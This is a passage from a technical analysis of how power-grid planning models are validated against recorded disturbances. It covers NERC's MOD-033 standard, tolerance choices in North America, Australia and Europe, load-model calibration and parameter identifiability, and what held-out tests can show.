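MOD-033 does not cover validating a complete interconnection model. In its rationale, NERC leaves that to "the Electric Reliability Organization (ERO) or its designees", meaning NERC or those it appoints. A coordinator still needs a model of the wider grid when a disturbance begins outside its area, and may find that somebody else is responsible for the error. The previous version of the standard included guidance to report such cases to NERC.

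In Order No. 901, FERC directed NERC to require a common framework for each interconnection, with a registered "modeling designee", for building and validating planning, operating and interconnection-wide models. This was more than MOD-033-3 requires, but FERC still found that the standard met the relevant directives.

In the West, WECC's modelling and validation group has checked the system model against real disturbances, and its two reports identify particular plants, errors and remedies. In the East, a working group of the Eastern Interconnection Reliability Assessment Group (ERAG) builds the shared cases. Its *MMWG Procedural Manual* (2026) sets out how regional coordinators create and maintain them, but a well-maintained case still needs testing against recordings. According to NASPI, NERC also began an initiative to compare power flow and dynamic models with PMU measurements.

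Published comparisons of simulated and measured frequency response are harder to find for the East than for the West. The 2003 reconstruction provides useful evidence about eastern power flow data but little evidence about governors. The western results depend on how particular plants were operating, so they cannot substitute for eastern comparisons.

### When a state estimator repeats the model's errors

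A state estimator calculates the voltages and angles that best fit the latest measurements, given a model of the network. It typically looks for the values x that minimise

J = Σ (z_i − h_i(x))² / σ_i²

where z_i is a measurement, σ_i its expected error and h_i(x) the value that the network model predicts for it. The result therefore depends on the model as well as the meters. If a planner checks a planning model against an estimator that uses the same faulty line data, the two may agree because they share the fault.

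Suppose a line's real reactance is 0.12 per unit, but both models list it as 0.10. The voltages at its ends are 1 per unit, and a meter correctly measures a flow of 1 per unit. The estimator calculates an angle of 5.7 degrees across the line, using the power flow formula given earlier. The planning model also gives 5.7 degrees, so the two match perfectly, but the real angle is 6.9 degrees. Both models also put the line's maximum transfer at 10 per unit, while the real limit is 8.3.

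PMUs at the two ends would expose the error because they measure the angle directly. Engineers can also calculate the line's reactance from measured voltages and power flows at each end. In a larger network, the estimator has more measurements than unknowns, so a wrong reactance may leave some readings that the estimator can't fit. An engineer may notice these mismatches when comparing the planning model with the raw readings, but could miss them when using only the estimator's smoothed output.

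NERC warns that state estimators based on the model under test can "make the system models appear to be better than they actually are". It considers raw control-room measurements generally good enough for the steady-state comparison and says an estimator is most useful where meters are noisy or badly calibrated. MOD-033 still accepts a state estimator case as evidence of actual behaviour.

An estimator can also fail to solve part of the system. The snapshot Shetye and colleagues used was missing one remote area for this reason. Leaving that area out reduced the damping in their simulation and shifted the oscillation's frequency. The PMU recordings showed the mismatch because they did not depend on the estimator.

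This independence will matter more as planners and operators bring their models together. Companion standards that FERC approved in February 2026 require owners to give operators models that are consistent with those they submit for planning. That should make studies easier to set up, but it removes a way of finding mistakes. In 2014 WECC's engineers noticed major errors in how wind plants were represented because the planning and operating models disagreed. If both models had contained the same errors, only a measurement could have revealed them.

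## Deciding how close a simulation must come

No simulation matches a recording exactly, so somebody has to decide how much error is acceptable. FERC's Order No. 693 (2007) referred to "the accuracy required" as if that level were already known, but MOD-033 gives no figure. NERC's *Technical Rationale* (2025) for the latest version of the standard leaves the decision to each planning coordinator.

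### Who sets the tolerance

While NERC was drafting the first version of MOD-033, one organisation asked what would happen if a coordinator treated only very large differences as unacceptable. In NERC's *Consideration of Comments* from January 2014, the drafting team replied that coordinators were in the best position to judge, and it set no upper limit. It expected the comparisons to help coordinators learn which differences mattered. That may be true, but a coordinator with a very loose tolerance can comply for years without having to correct its model.

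In an April 2025 draft of the rationale, NERC explained that it had not been more specific because the right validation method depends on the circumstances, so validation "does not easily lend itself to Reliability Standards requirement language". It added that coordinators should use engineering judgment to evaluate a model's performance. NERC had removed both passages by August, but the coordinator still decides how close a simulation must come.

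### NERC's example tolerances

The August rationale gives some figures for the steady-state comparison. They come from a reference document by the North American Transmission Forum, an industry group, and NERC describes them as illustrative.

| Quantity | Acceptable difference |
|---|---|
| Voltage at 500 kV and above | ±2% |
| Voltage at 230 to 345 kV | ±3% |
| Voltage at 100 to 230 kV | ±4% |
| Voltage at a generator's bus | ±2% |
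| Real power flow | ±10% or ±100 MW |
| Reactive power flow | ±20% or ±200 Mvar |
| Loading of a line or transformer | ±10% of its normal rating |

NERC does not explain whether a flow has to meet both limits or only one. This matters because a simulation could meet the 100 MW limit while showing a line carrying 50 MW south when it is really carrying 50 MW north. On a line carrying 3,000 MW, the 10 percent limit allows an error of 300 MW, three times the 100 MW limit. An overload can also go undetected under the last row, because a model could pass while showing a line at 95 percent of its rating when the line is really at 105 percent.

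For dynamic events, NERC accepts less precise guidelines. A coordinator may plot the simulated and recorded curves on the same graph and judge by eye whether they are similar, or it may require the simulated rise time (how long the response takes to make most of its initial change) to be within 20 percent of the recorded one. In either case, NERC wants both curves to lead to consistent conclusions.

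When an engineer judges a simulation by eye, the verdict depends partly on the scale of the graph. The unmodified planning case that Shetye and colleagues tested missed the lowest recorded frequency by almost 0.1 Hz. That gap is easy to overlook on a graph running from 59 to 61 Hz, where it takes up about a twentieth of the height, but it takes up about a quarter of a graph running from 59.6 to 60 Hz.

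### Four ways to measure the error

Numerical measures avoid this problem. Let y_i be the recorded value at each of N instants and s_i the simulated value. Let R be the range of the recording, from its lowest value to its highest. The peak error is the largest gap between the curves:

peak error = max |s_i − y_i| / R

The normalised root-mean-square error (NRMSE) summarises the gaps over the whole comparison, giving more weight to large ones:

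NRMSE = √[(1/N) Σ (s_i − y_i)²] / R

For oscillations, engineers also compare the frequency f and the damping ratio ζ of the two curves:

frequency error = (f_sim − f_rec) / f_rec

damping error = ζ_sim − ζ_rec

The divisor in the first two formulas is a choice. If a 200 MW plant changes its output by 20 MW after a disturbance and the model is wrong by 10 MW, the error is 5 percent of the plant's rating but 50 percent of the change. A report that gives a percentage error therefore also has to state the divisor.

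The measures can also disagree about whether a model is any good. Take a swing at 0.25 Hz, about the frequency of the one that broke up the western grid in 1996. Its real damping ratio is −2 percent, so it grows, but the model gives it +2 percent, so it dies away. When the damping ratio is small, the size of a swing after t seconds is

A(t) = A₀ e^(−2πfζt)

The table compares the two curves over the first 3 seconds and over a full minute, assuming that they start together.

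| | First 3 seconds | First 60 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded size at the end, as a multiple of the start | 1.10 | 6.6 |
| Simulated size at the end, as a multiple of the start | 0.91 | 0.15 |
| Peak error | 6% | 50% |
| NRMSE | 4% | 17% |
| Frequency error | 0% | 0% |
| Damping error | 4 percentage points | 4 percentage points |

After 3 seconds, the model would pass a 10 percent limit on either peak error or NRMSE. It would also pass NERC's rise-time guideline, because the real and simulated curves rise at almost the same rate. After a minute, the real swings are more than 40 times as large as the simulated ones, yet a coordinator who allowed an NRMSE of 20 percent would still accept the model. A minute is realistic, since the western grid took 75 seconds to break up after the first generator tripped at McNary.

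The damping error shows the problem, but engineers need several cycles to measure it reliably, and 3 seconds covers only three quarters of one. So the length of the comparison matters as much as the tolerance.

Even a perfect model can fail if the recording is mistimed. The clock in the older western recording system could be half a second late, which would shift the recording of a steady 0.25 Hz swing by 45 degrees. The peak error would then be 38 percent and the NRMSE 27 percent, both much worse than in the unstable case scored over 3 seconds. The frequency and damping errors would still be zero, so the mismatch would point to timing rather than to the grid model's stability.

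### Australia's numerical limits

The Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO), which runs the grid in the east and south of the country, sets numerical limits for models of individual plants. This makes its rules closer in purpose to MOD-026-2, the generator standard, than to MOD-033. AEMO's *Power Systems Model Guidelines* (2023) contains these main requirements:

| What engineers compare | Tolerance |
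|---|---|
| Response of a synchronous plant's controls at 0.1 to 5 Hz | Size within 10%, phase within 5 degrees |
| Steep changes in output | Within 10% of the change, or within 20 milliseconds, whichever is looser |
| Real and reactive power during the disturbance | Within 10% of the total change |
| Oscillations at 0.1 to 5 Hz | Frequency and damping within 10% |
| Real and reactive power after settling | Within 2% of the plant's capacity or 10% of the change, whichever is stricter |

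The allowance for steep changes accounts for small timing errors. When output drops almost vertically, a simulation that is 10 milliseconds late has a very large error for those 10 milliseconds, even if it is otherwise perfect.

Most of these limits apply to 95 percent of the samples in what AEMO calls the transient window, which runs from the start of the disturbance until the response has returned to within 5 percent of the model's largest change. The simulated swing in the example above, with a damping ratio of +2 percent, would take about 95 seconds to shrink to 5 percent of its starting size. Engineers following AEMO's definition would therefore have to keep comparing the curves long after the real swings had become dangerous.

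The 5 percent of samples that may fall outside the limits add up to a tenth of a second in a two-second window. An inverter can malfunction seriously in that time. At Blue Cut, inverters tripped within 10 milliseconds of misreading the grid's frequency. A model that leaves out such a trip will still fail the comparison, because the real plant's output stays at zero long afterwards. But a model that leaves out a brief dip in output could pass. AEMO separately prohibits models from showing behaviour that the plant doesn't have, and requires them to trip or become unstable when the plant would.

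AEMO or the local network company can demand more tests or a revised model if it decides that a plant's inaccurate model puts the grid's security at risk, could harm other network users, or could prevent the plant from meeting its performance standards. It can also restrict how the plant operates until the problem is resolved. Under MOD-033, by contrast, the coordinator follows its own guidelines for resolving differences, which may involve little more than asking the owner for better data.

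The Australian rules leave a lot to judgment. AEMO and the network company may relax the limits if a change in the network, or in the wind or sunlight, contributed to the mismatch. They may also accept less testing or looser tolerances for a plant that is unlikely to affect its surroundings much. The numerical limits do not apply to the composite load model.

### Tests of whether a model is usable

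AEMO runs another set of tests before it accepts a model for connection studies. These mainly check whether the model is stable and consistent, and many require no measurements. AEMO's *Dynamic Model Acceptance Test Guideline* (2024) requires a model to hold its voltage, frequency and power constant when nothing disturbs it, and to remain numerically stable in runs of up to five minutes. Its results should stay reasonably consistent when engineers halve or double the simulation's time step. If the results don't, some of the behaviour comes from how the program solves the equations.

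Engineers also run the same disturbances in the plant's positive sequence and EMT models and compare the results. They repeat the tests on strong and weak grids. The short-circuit ratio measures grid strength by comparing the current the grid can deliver in a fault with the size of the plant. AEMO expects an EMT model at full power to trip when this ratio is only 1, unless the developer shows that the real plant would keep running. A model that never trips would look more stable but would probably be wrong.

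After the tests, AEMO accepts the model, rejects it or asks for improvements. It warns that acceptance does not mean the plant complies with its performance standards, and the owner must still validate the model after connection. Like ERCOT's 20-second run with no disturbance, these tests cannot show whether a model has the right settings.

### European measures and limits

By contrast, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) standard for validating wind-plant models, *Wind energy generation systems* (2020), specifies how to calculate the error but sets no accuracy requirement. Engineers can either feed a recorded voltage into the model or simulate the surrounding grid as well. They then calculate error statistics in defined time windows around a voltage dip, so that a long, quiet period after the fault doesn't dilute a large error during it.

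The IEC standard requires comparing simulations with recordings for balanced and unbalanced voltage dips and voltage swells. For a change in a control setting, engineers compare features such as the settling time, which is how long the response takes to enter and stay within a chosen band around its final value. A badly chosen band can distort this comparison. In the standard's example, a small ripple crosses the edge of the band in the recording but not in the simulation, so the two settling times may differ greatly even though the curves are almost the same.

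The IEC standard for wind-plant models sets no pass/fail limits, so a grid operator or certifier has to add them. Germany does this in its FGW TR4 guideline. Engineers at FGH, a German firm, explain that it follows the IEC's procedures and adds specific tolerances (Döll, Ali and colleagues, *Offshore Grid Compliance*, 2025). The guideline is part of the process for showing that a plant meets the connection rules, so a model that misses the tolerances cannot be used in that process without changes. Denmark's grid operator, Energinet, also publishes permissible deviations in its *Requirements for simulation models*.

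Fixed rules can lag behind the equipment they cover. Döll and colleagues found that the German guideline's chapter on plants connected through high-voltage direct-current lines was still very general and included no plausibility tests. Two German grid operators, Amprion and 50Hertz, had written their own more detailed requirements for offshore connections, so a developer could face one set of criteria for certification and another from the operator.

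### The case for judgment, and for limits set in advance

In its 2010 white paper, NERC argued that engineers should not reduce validation to "a simple pass/fail" under rigid criteria. Every model leaves something out, and engineers must understand both the equipment and the purpose of the study to judge whether the omission matters. NERC wanted models that could reasonably predict the outcome of an event. A model that showed the growing swings of August 1996 would have met that goal even if its curves did not exactly match the recorded ones. NERC also preferred a model that fitted several events fairly well to one that closely matched only one.

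The repaired 1996 model supports this argument. Its last simulated swings had a damping ratio of −6.35 percent, against −7.62 percent in the recording. The recorded value differs from the simulated one by 20 percent, twice the 10 percent AEMO allows for a plant. Yet the repaired model correctly showed that the grid was unstable, which the standard model had not. A planner who rejected the repaired model for missing AEMO's limit and went back to the standard one would have made a serious mistake.

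A percentage limit on damping is also hard to apply when damping is near zero. If the simulated damping ratio is 0.5 percent, a 10 percent tolerance allows an error of only 0.05 percentage points, yet two analyses of the same 1996 recording gave damping ratios that differed by more than one percentage point. The limit is too strict when damping is low, which is when engineers most need a usable comparison.

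Whether a model passes can even depend on how damping is defined. For the strongest oscillation in WECC's May 2013 study, the simulated and recorded damping ratios differed by about 5 percent. AEMO instead measures damping by how fast an oscillation decays, which also depends on its frequency. By this measure the difference was just over 10 percent, so the same match would narrowly fail. The choice of definition seems a poor reason for a planner to treat the model differently.

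But engineers relying on judgment can also excuse a mismatch that deserves more attention. In the same study, the simulated damping of the North-South A oscillation was nearly three times the recorded value, which WECC's engineers attributed to the difficulty of measuring it. If a limit had been set beforehand, they would have had to show that measurement error could explain a gap that large, or look for a fault in the model.

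The judgment also depends on who makes it. In the same white paper, NERC warned that many organisations lacked enough trained staff for validation and that large numbers of experienced engineers would soon retire. Less experienced staff may have trouble telling an unimportant difference from a dangerous one. An owner who would have to pay for new tests also has a reason to accept a doubtful match. This is harder to do when everyone has agreed on a limit for the acceptable difference before seeing the curves.

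Fixed error limits are not enough either. A tighter limit would not have exposed the unknown trip setting in the earlier solar plant example, and engineers cannot tell from a large error alone what caused it.

A limit should probably determine when engineers must investigate an error, and the engineers should then judge what caused it and whether it affects the study. AEMO takes this approach to the timing of sudden events. It concedes a numerical rule is hard to write, so it asks that the response be explainable and that any inconsistency be investigated. Unless the explanation includes evidence that another engineer can check, the limit will have little effect.

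### Working back from a transfer limit

Planners can choose a better tolerance if they start from the decision that the model will support. In the two-line example used earlier to explain transfer limits, the simulated maximum for the surviving line was 3,000 MW, and the engineer subtracted a tenth to set a limit of 2,700 MW. More generally, if the simulated maximum is L_sim and the margin is a fraction m, the operating limit is

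L_set = (1 − m) L_sim

The limit is safe only if the real maximum is at least L_set. If the margin had no other purpose, the model could overstate the maximum by as much as 300 MW. But the margin also has to cover things like metering errors and unexpected changes in flow. If the engineer reserves half of it for those, the model may overstate the maximum by at most 150 MW, so the real line must be able to carry at least 2,850 MW.

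The engineer can then turn this into a tolerance for voltage. The maximum power is proportional to the product of the voltages at the two ends. If the model overstates both by a fraction v, the real maximum is

L_real = (1 − v)² L_sim

An error of 2 percent leaves a real maximum of 2,881 MW, which is enough. Errors of 3 and 4 percent leave 2,823 MW and 2,765 MW, which are too low. The largest acceptable error is about 2.5 percent. NERC's example tolerance of 2 percent for 500 kV lines would be suitable here, but the 3 and 4 percent it suggests for lower voltages would not. This limit applies to the voltage after one line has failed, so a good match on a normal day is not enough to show that a model meets it.

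Planners could allow more error on the cautious side, since a model that understates voltage wastes capacity but does not put the grid at risk. NERC's example tolerances, however, are the same in both directions.

The same method gives a damping tolerance in percentage points. Hauer and Dagle gave a damping ratio of 4 percent as the danger threshold for the West. If a planner wants the real ratio to stay above that threshold and the simulated ratio at the transfer limit is 6 percent, the model can overstate damping by no more than 2 points. If the simulated ratio is 12 percent, the model can overstate damping by up to 8 points. The same model can therefore be accurate enough when the grid is lightly loaded but not when it is near its limit.

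A general-purpose tolerance may be too loose for a particular decision. In Venkatasubramanian and Li's reconstruction of August 1996, the flow on the California-Oregon Intertie was about 4,400 MW, only 170 MW above the final stability limit. NERC's example tolerance of 10 percent on real power flow would have allowed an error of about 440 MW.

This method may give the wrong tolerance if the model has the wrong structure, because engineers usually have to use the same model to calculate how a transfer limit depends on voltage or damping. They can repeat the calculation with different load models and control settings and use the strictest tolerance that results. This does not guarantee a bound on the error, since all the versions may share a fault.

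A planner who works this way can also adjust the limit when a model fails. If a comparison shows that the model in the two-line example overstates the voltages by 4 percent, the planner can start from the real maximum of 2,765 MW and subtract the 150 MW reserved for other uncertainties. The limit falls from 2,700 to 2,615 MW until somebody corrects the model. The companies that use the line have a reason to get the model corrected, because they lose 85 MW of capacity until then.

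## Fitting past disturbances and predicting new ones

Comparing a model with a recording tests it on a past disturbance, but planners need it to be right about future ones, which may be larger or of a different kind. The load model that western utilities used from 2002 to 2014 matched the oscillations engineers had fitted it to, but it failed badly on slow voltage recovery.

### One motor percentage for the whole West

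Bonneville's engineers could reproduce the growing oscillations of August 1996 only by modeling part of the load as motors. On 4 August 2000, another poorly damped oscillation on the western grid gave engineers a chance to test that assumption. NERC reports that they first had to make several other changes to the model, notably to its stabilizer data. They then adjusted the percentage of motors until the simulation matched the north-south swings of both 1996 and 2000, so the 2000 event became part of the fit and was no longer an independent test of the motor assumption.

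*An interim dynamic induction motor model for stability studies in the WSCC* (Pereira, Kosterev and colleagues, 2002) describes the resulting model, in which motors make up about 20 percent of every load and the rest follows the utilities' existing static data. *Composite Load Model Development and Implementation* (Kosterev, 2015) adds that the motor data represented large fans, and that engineers connected the motors directly to the high-voltage network. Kosterev calls this the only practical option at the time.

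The fitted motor share of 20 percent was the same in Seattle and Phoenix, and in every season. *Improving Dynamic Load and Generator Response Performance Tools*, a study of modelling needs in California, notes that planners used summer load characteristics even in winter reliability assessments. It also cites surveys in which motors made up around 60 percent of load. Combining thousands of loads with the distribution lines that feed them seemed to weaken the motors' effect, but nobody fully understood why. The 20 percent figure may therefore have partly compensated for things the model left out.

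### The slow recovery that the model missed

In July 2004 a fault struck a 115 kV line in Southern California Edison's Valley area. Circuit breakers cleared it within four cycles, or 67 milliseconds, but the voltage then stayed low for about 30 seconds. In a simulation with the standard western model, the voltage returned to normal immediately. NERC reports that simulations of other fault-induced delayed voltage recovery (FIDVR) events with the interim model also showed instant recovery.

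Air conditioners had stalled, and the interim model could represent neither the stalling nor the distribution lines that supply them, so a different percentage would not have fixed the mismatch. When engineers imposed the current of stalled motors on the simulation, it represented the July 2004 event adequately.

The case shows that a model can match two large disturbances and still be wrong about a third. Pereira and colleagues designed the model mainly for heavy north-to-south flows at the summer peak, and it may still have been good for that. But engineers can learn little from an oscillation across the whole grid about whether compressors will stall near one substation, so it would be a mistake to rely on a model fitted to oscillations to predict voltage recovery. Edison already knew about the behaviour the model missed. It had observed slow voltage recovery in the 1980s and simulated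 one such event in 1997, well before the western council adopted the interim model.

Shetye and colleagues knowingly used the same 20 percent in their 2018 study of a frequency disturbance. They had no way to transfer the newer load data to the operators' model, and slow voltage recovery was not a concern in that event. This was reasonable because whether a model is good enough depends on the question it is used to answer.

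The composite load model that replaced the interim one erred in the opposite direction. Engineers could tune it to match the August 2000 oscillation and several FIDVR events, but it predicted far more stalling than utilities had seen outside the Valley area. WECC therefore first introduced the model with the stalling feature switched off.

*Development and Implementation of Composite Load Model in WECC* (Kosterev, Wen and colleagues, 2015) gives a likely reason. The first laboratory tests led to default settings under which a motor stalled if the voltage stayed below 60 percent for two cycles. Later tests showed that a motor stalls more easily when the voltage drops suddenly, especially as the waveform crosses zero. In a real fault, the voltage takes about a cycle to fall because motors feed power back into the grid. That delay of about a sixtieth of a second can determine whether a compressor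 keeps running. Measurements on real equipment can therefore also mislead if the test conditions differ from those in the event.

The FIDVR recordings were also biased, with few from outside the Valley area. Kosterev asked for more recordings of large faults that did not cause slow recovery. A model fitted only to events in which motors stalled may predict stalling too readily.

### June 2004: right about frequency, wrong about reactive power

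A model can also pass and fail on the same event. At 07:40:56 on 14 June 2004, a fault began near the Palo Verde nuclear plant in Arizona. It lasted almost 39 seconds because several relays failed. *Reducing Blackout Risk by a Wide-Area Control System (WACS)* reports that about 4,589 MW of generation tripped. Flow on the California-Oregon Intertie swung from 2,650 to 5,500 MW and settled at 4,500 MW several minutes later. The limit that morning was 3,200 MW because one of the intertie's lines was out of service. The grid stayed together, although the loss was well beyond what the planning criteria required it to survive.

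According to NERC, simulations reproduced the frequency and the flows on major paths reasonably well but overstated Palo Verde's reactive output by nearly 50 percent. An engineer who compared only frequency and flows would have accepted the model. Those quantities depend mainly on how governors replace lost real power. Reactive output at low voltage, the quantity that matters in a study of voltage collapse, depends on magnetic saturation and exciter limits.

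Agrawal and Kosterev (2007), in *Model Validation Studies for a Disturbance Event*, had to adjust a large nuclear plant's saturation and over-excitation models to get a satisfactory match. They then used the corrected data to simulate several "what if" scenarios. A correction fitted to one event is a weak basis for such predictions, but this one had independent support from Bonneville's measurements at hydroelectric plants, which had shown the same kind of error. Those measurements suggested that the problem was in the saturation equations rather than in something specific to that event.

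### When data cannot choose between parameters

*Comparing analytic and data-driven approaches to parameter identifiability* (2024) defines identifiability as the ability to infer a model's parameter values uniquely from data. If two sets of values produce the same output, modelers cannot tell which set is right by collecting more of that output.

Engineers can check for this with a sensitivity matrix. Let y_i be the simulated outputs at different instants and θ_j the parameters. Each entry shows how much one output changes when one parameter rises slightly:

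S_ij = ∂y_i / ∂θ_j

If the measurement errors are independent and have standard deviation σ, the Fisher information matrix is

F = SᵀS / σ²

It measures how much information the recording contains about the parameters. The variance of any unbiased estimate of θ_j is at least the jth diagonal entry of F⁻¹. If two columns of S are proportional, F has no inverse, and the data cannot separate the effects of the two corresponding parameters.

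Suppose that a substation supplies 1,000 MW. Air conditioners make up a share a of the load, and commercial three-phase motors make up a share b. During a mild oscillation all of them keep running, and suppose that they respond alike. The recording then depends only on the sum:

y = a + b, so S = [1 1] and F = (1/σ²) [1 1; 1 1]

The determinant of F is zero. Suppose the recording shows a total of 40 percent, and a deep voltage dip occurs some months later. The air conditioners stall and draw twice their normal power at the low voltage that follows, while the commercial motors disconnect. The load therefore changes by 1,000 MW × (a − b).

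| Air conditioners (a) | Commercial motors (b) | Sum seen in the mild event | Change in load after the deep dip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10% | 40% | +200 MW |
| 20% | 20% | 40% | 0 |
| 10% | 30% | 40% | −200 MW |

All three models match the mild event perfectly, but their predictions differ on whether the load will rise or fall in the new event. Data from a thousand more mild events would determine the sum very precisely but give no information about the difference.

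Two parameters rarely have exactly the same effect, but noise can make them nearly as hard to separate. Suppose a second measurement gives a + 0.95b and each measurement has a standard error of 1 percentage point. Subtracting one from the other gives 0.05b, so the standard error of b is √2 / 0.05, about 28 percentage points.

The composite load model has more than 120 parameters, and some of them offset each other in this way. *Diffusion Model-based Parameter Estimation in Dynamic Power Systems* (2024) describes a method that generated 1,000 parameter sets for the same target response. The air conditioners' power factor and the electronic load's initial reactive power rose and fell together across the sets, and such combinations gave similar curves after the fault.

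*Identifiability-Guided Composite Load Modeling of AI Data Centers* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a model on a simulated data centre where half of the cooling load came from motors connected directly to the supply and half from motors behind electronic drives. When trained on the power of each part of the data centre, the model estimated the directly connected share at 0.54. When trained only on the total, it estimated 0.19, and the simulated cooling response was badly wrong. The fit to total real power was still almost as good, with R², which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for a model no better than predicting the average, falling from 0.948 to 0.924.

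They also calculated that engineers could identify the share from a voltage dip if the overall size of the cooling load was already known. Otherwise, the Fisher information about the share was negligible.

### Four ways to calibrate

**Least squares** looks for the parameters that minimise the squared differences between simulation and recording:

J(θ) = Σ (y_i − ŷ_i(θ))² / σ²

In the substation example, J is zero for every pair that adds up to 40 percent, so the answer depends on where the program starts. A typical program that starts from 25 and 5 percent will add 5 points to each and stop at 30 and 10. If it starts from 5 and 25, it will stop at 10 and 30, which gives the opposite prediction for the deep dip.

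**Kalman filtering** updates the estimate each time a new sample arrives:

θ_new = θ_old + K (y − ŷ)

The gain K is larger for parameters that are more uncertain and have more effect on the output. This suits parameters that drift, such as the mix of load through a day. But if the filter starts with equal, unrelated uncertainty about the two shares, it too splits the correction equally, so the starting guess still determines the difference between them. A well-tuned filter's output will at least show that this difference remains uncertain.

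**Bayesian inference** combines the recording with what engineers believed beforehand:

p(θ | y) ∝ p(y | θ) p(θ)

If every split is equally plausible, air conditioners could make up from 0 to 40 percent of the load, and the predicted change ranges from −400 to +400 MW. If a customer survey puts their share between 25 and 35 percent, the range narrows to between +100 and +300 MW. The survey then shows that the change is positive, which the recording alone does not show.

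An **ensemble** is a collection of models that all fit the recording reasonably well. The engineer simulates the new disturbance with each model and looks at the spread of results to see whether a conclusion depends on parameters that the recording did not determine. This does not help with an error that all the models share. For example, a thousand versions of the interim load model with different motor percentages would probably all have shown the voltage recovering immediately after the July 2004 fault.

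Calibration can still improve greatly on default values. *Observability and parameter estimation of a generic model* (2025) estimated parameters for DER_A, the model of small distributed generators, that reduced the error by 76 percent for real power and 86 percent for reactive power compared with NERC's suggested values. These figures measure the improvement in fit to a disturbance, and some of any such improvement may come from overfitting, where the parameters adapt to noise or to errors elsewhere in the model. The usual sign of overfitting is a larger error on disturbances that engineers did not use for the fit.

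### What tests on unseen disturbances found

In a held-out test, engineers calibrate a model on some disturbances, freeze its parameters and then simulate others. Two studies from October 2026 did this with load models, using simulated disturbances instead of real recordings so the researchers knew the true response exactly.

Woo, Paduani and colleagues (2026), in *Reinsertion-Aware Parameter Estimation of the WECC Composite Load Model*, estimated 50 parameters from one five-cycle fault. They first used playback with four search methods, all of which matched the recorded power almost perfectly, although the parameters were wrong by 17 to 20 percent of their allowed range on average. The fitted loads produced larger errors when the researchers put them back into a simulated grid, where the load affects the voltage.

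They proposed connecting the load to a small, adjustable model of the surrounding grid during the fit, so that the voltage has to match as well. They then tested this method on three faults at other places. In one set of tests, the true load was a composite load model. In the other, it was a group of detailed distribution feeders, which the composite model can only approximate. The table gives the error in real power for a load of about 56 MW.

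| Method and true load | Fitted fault | Average of the three unseen faults |
|---|---|---|
| New method, composite load | 0.48 MW | 0.51 MW |
| New method, detailed feeders | 0.61 MW | 1.67 MW |
| Best playback result in each column, detailed feeders | 2.24 MW | 1.77 MW |

The new method was nearly as accurate on unseen faults as on the fitted one when the model had the right structure, even though the model's parameters were off by about 21 percent. When the structure was only approximate, the method's error nearly tripled.

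Woo and colleagues report that their method reduced the real-power error by 73 percent on the fitted fault and by about 34 percent on average over all four faults, including the fitted one. Based on their figures for the three unseen faults alone, its real-power error was only about 6 percent lower than that of the best playback method, and its reactive-power error was about 2 percent higher. Most of the method's advantage therefore disappeared on new faults, even though they were of the same type and on the same grid.

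Lin and colleagues ran 12,600 simulations of a data centre, covering 69 kinds of disturbance. They used 47 kinds for training, 10 for tuning and the other 12 for the final test, so the test included only kinds of disturbance that were absent from training. Their model combined physical equations with learned parts and reached an R² of 0.948 for total real power. The best purely data-driven model, a neural network for time series, reached 0.856.

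The two models differed much more in a harder test, in which the researchers trained them on shallow voltage dips and tested them on deep ones. The R² during the disturbance was 0.750 for the physical model and 0.033 for the neural network, which was hardly better than predicting the average. The physical model had equations for the motors, and the researchers had supplied the voltage at which backup power takes over. The neural network had to learn all of this from shallow dips.

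This is good evidence that physical structure helps a model extrapolate, but the test was favourable because the simulated data centre had the same physical structure as the model. A real data centre may contain equipment that neither the simulation nor the model includes. A physical model also needs suitable parameters. *Dynamic Load Model for Data Centers with Pattern-Consistent Calibration* (2026) compared three models under identical simulated faults with ten data centres on a test grid. The calibrated physical model came closest to the reference, but the uncalibrated one had a wider range of errors than a simple ZIP model with the same protection settings.

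Nobody knows the true parameters behind field data. *System-wide Instrument Transformer Calibration and Line Parameter Estimation Using PMU Data* (2025) therefore estimated line parameters twice, once from Monday, Wednesday and Friday recordings and once from Tuesday and Thursday recordings. Agreement between the two sets of estimates shows that they are repeatable in normal operation, although both could contain the same error.

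### What five successes can show

Even a perfect record on held-out events says little if the record is short. Suppose that an engineer compares a frozen model with five new disturbances in ten years, and it passes every time. If the model has a probability p of failing on any one event, its chance of passing n in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound on p is the value at which that chance falls to 5 percent:

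(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For five events, p is about 45 percent. A model that fails on 45 percent of events would still have a 5 percent chance of passing all five, so the record cannot rule out a failure rate that high. This does not mean that the model has a 45 percent chance of failing next time. The table shows how many successes a stronger claim would need, and how long they would take at the same pace of one every two years.

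| Successes without a failure | Upper bound on the chance of failure | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 10 years |
| 10 | 26% | 20 years |
| 20 | 14% | 40 years |
| 59 | 5% | 118 years |
| 299 | 1% | 598 years |

This pace is close to the minimum that MOD-033 allows. Comparisons can accumulate faster for plant models. At ten playbacks a year, 59 comparisons would take about six years.

The calculation also assumes that the events are independent and alike, and that the model stays the same. Forty recordings of one disturbance count as one event. Five summer afternoons with similar flows may amount to little more than one test. If engineers correct the model after the third event, the first two successes apply only to the older version. A single failure weakens the record considerably, since four successes out of five give an upper bound of about 66 percent on the failure rate.

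### Why large disturbances are different

In a small disturbance, the grid's response is roughly proportional to the size of the disturbance. A large one can stall motors, drive exciters to their limits and activate trip settings for the first time. The parameters that control these effects barely affect a recording of a small disturbance, so their columns in the sensitivity matrix are close to zero. Kosterev observed that the composite load model changed the results noticeably in large disturbances and near the operating limit, but much less in small disturbances. Recordings of small disturbances therefore provide little evidence about the parts of the model that matter most for setting an operating limit.

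Suppose a model has matched 100 disturbances, 98 mild and two severe. Treated as one group, they give an upper bound of about 3 percent on the model's failure rate. The two severe events alone give a bound of 78 percent, which is the relevant figure if the next event is severe.

Engineers have to wait for disturbances to see how load behaves under extreme conditions, as lecture slides from Texas A&M University (2025) point out. Transfer limits exist to prevent the worst disturbances, so engineers will have fewer recordings of severe events when operators do their job well. In the June 2004 event, voltage near the Oregon-California border fell from 548 to 443 kV, a drop of 19 percent. Few recordings from the main western network include a swing that large.

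Small differences also matter more near a threshold. Lin and colleagues compared their data-centre model with an industry model in 27 simulated faults. The two models gave similar results in 24. In the other three, the voltage came close to a protection setting, and the models predicted different amounts of load staying connected. Their voltages then differed by as much as 33 percent of the normal voltage.

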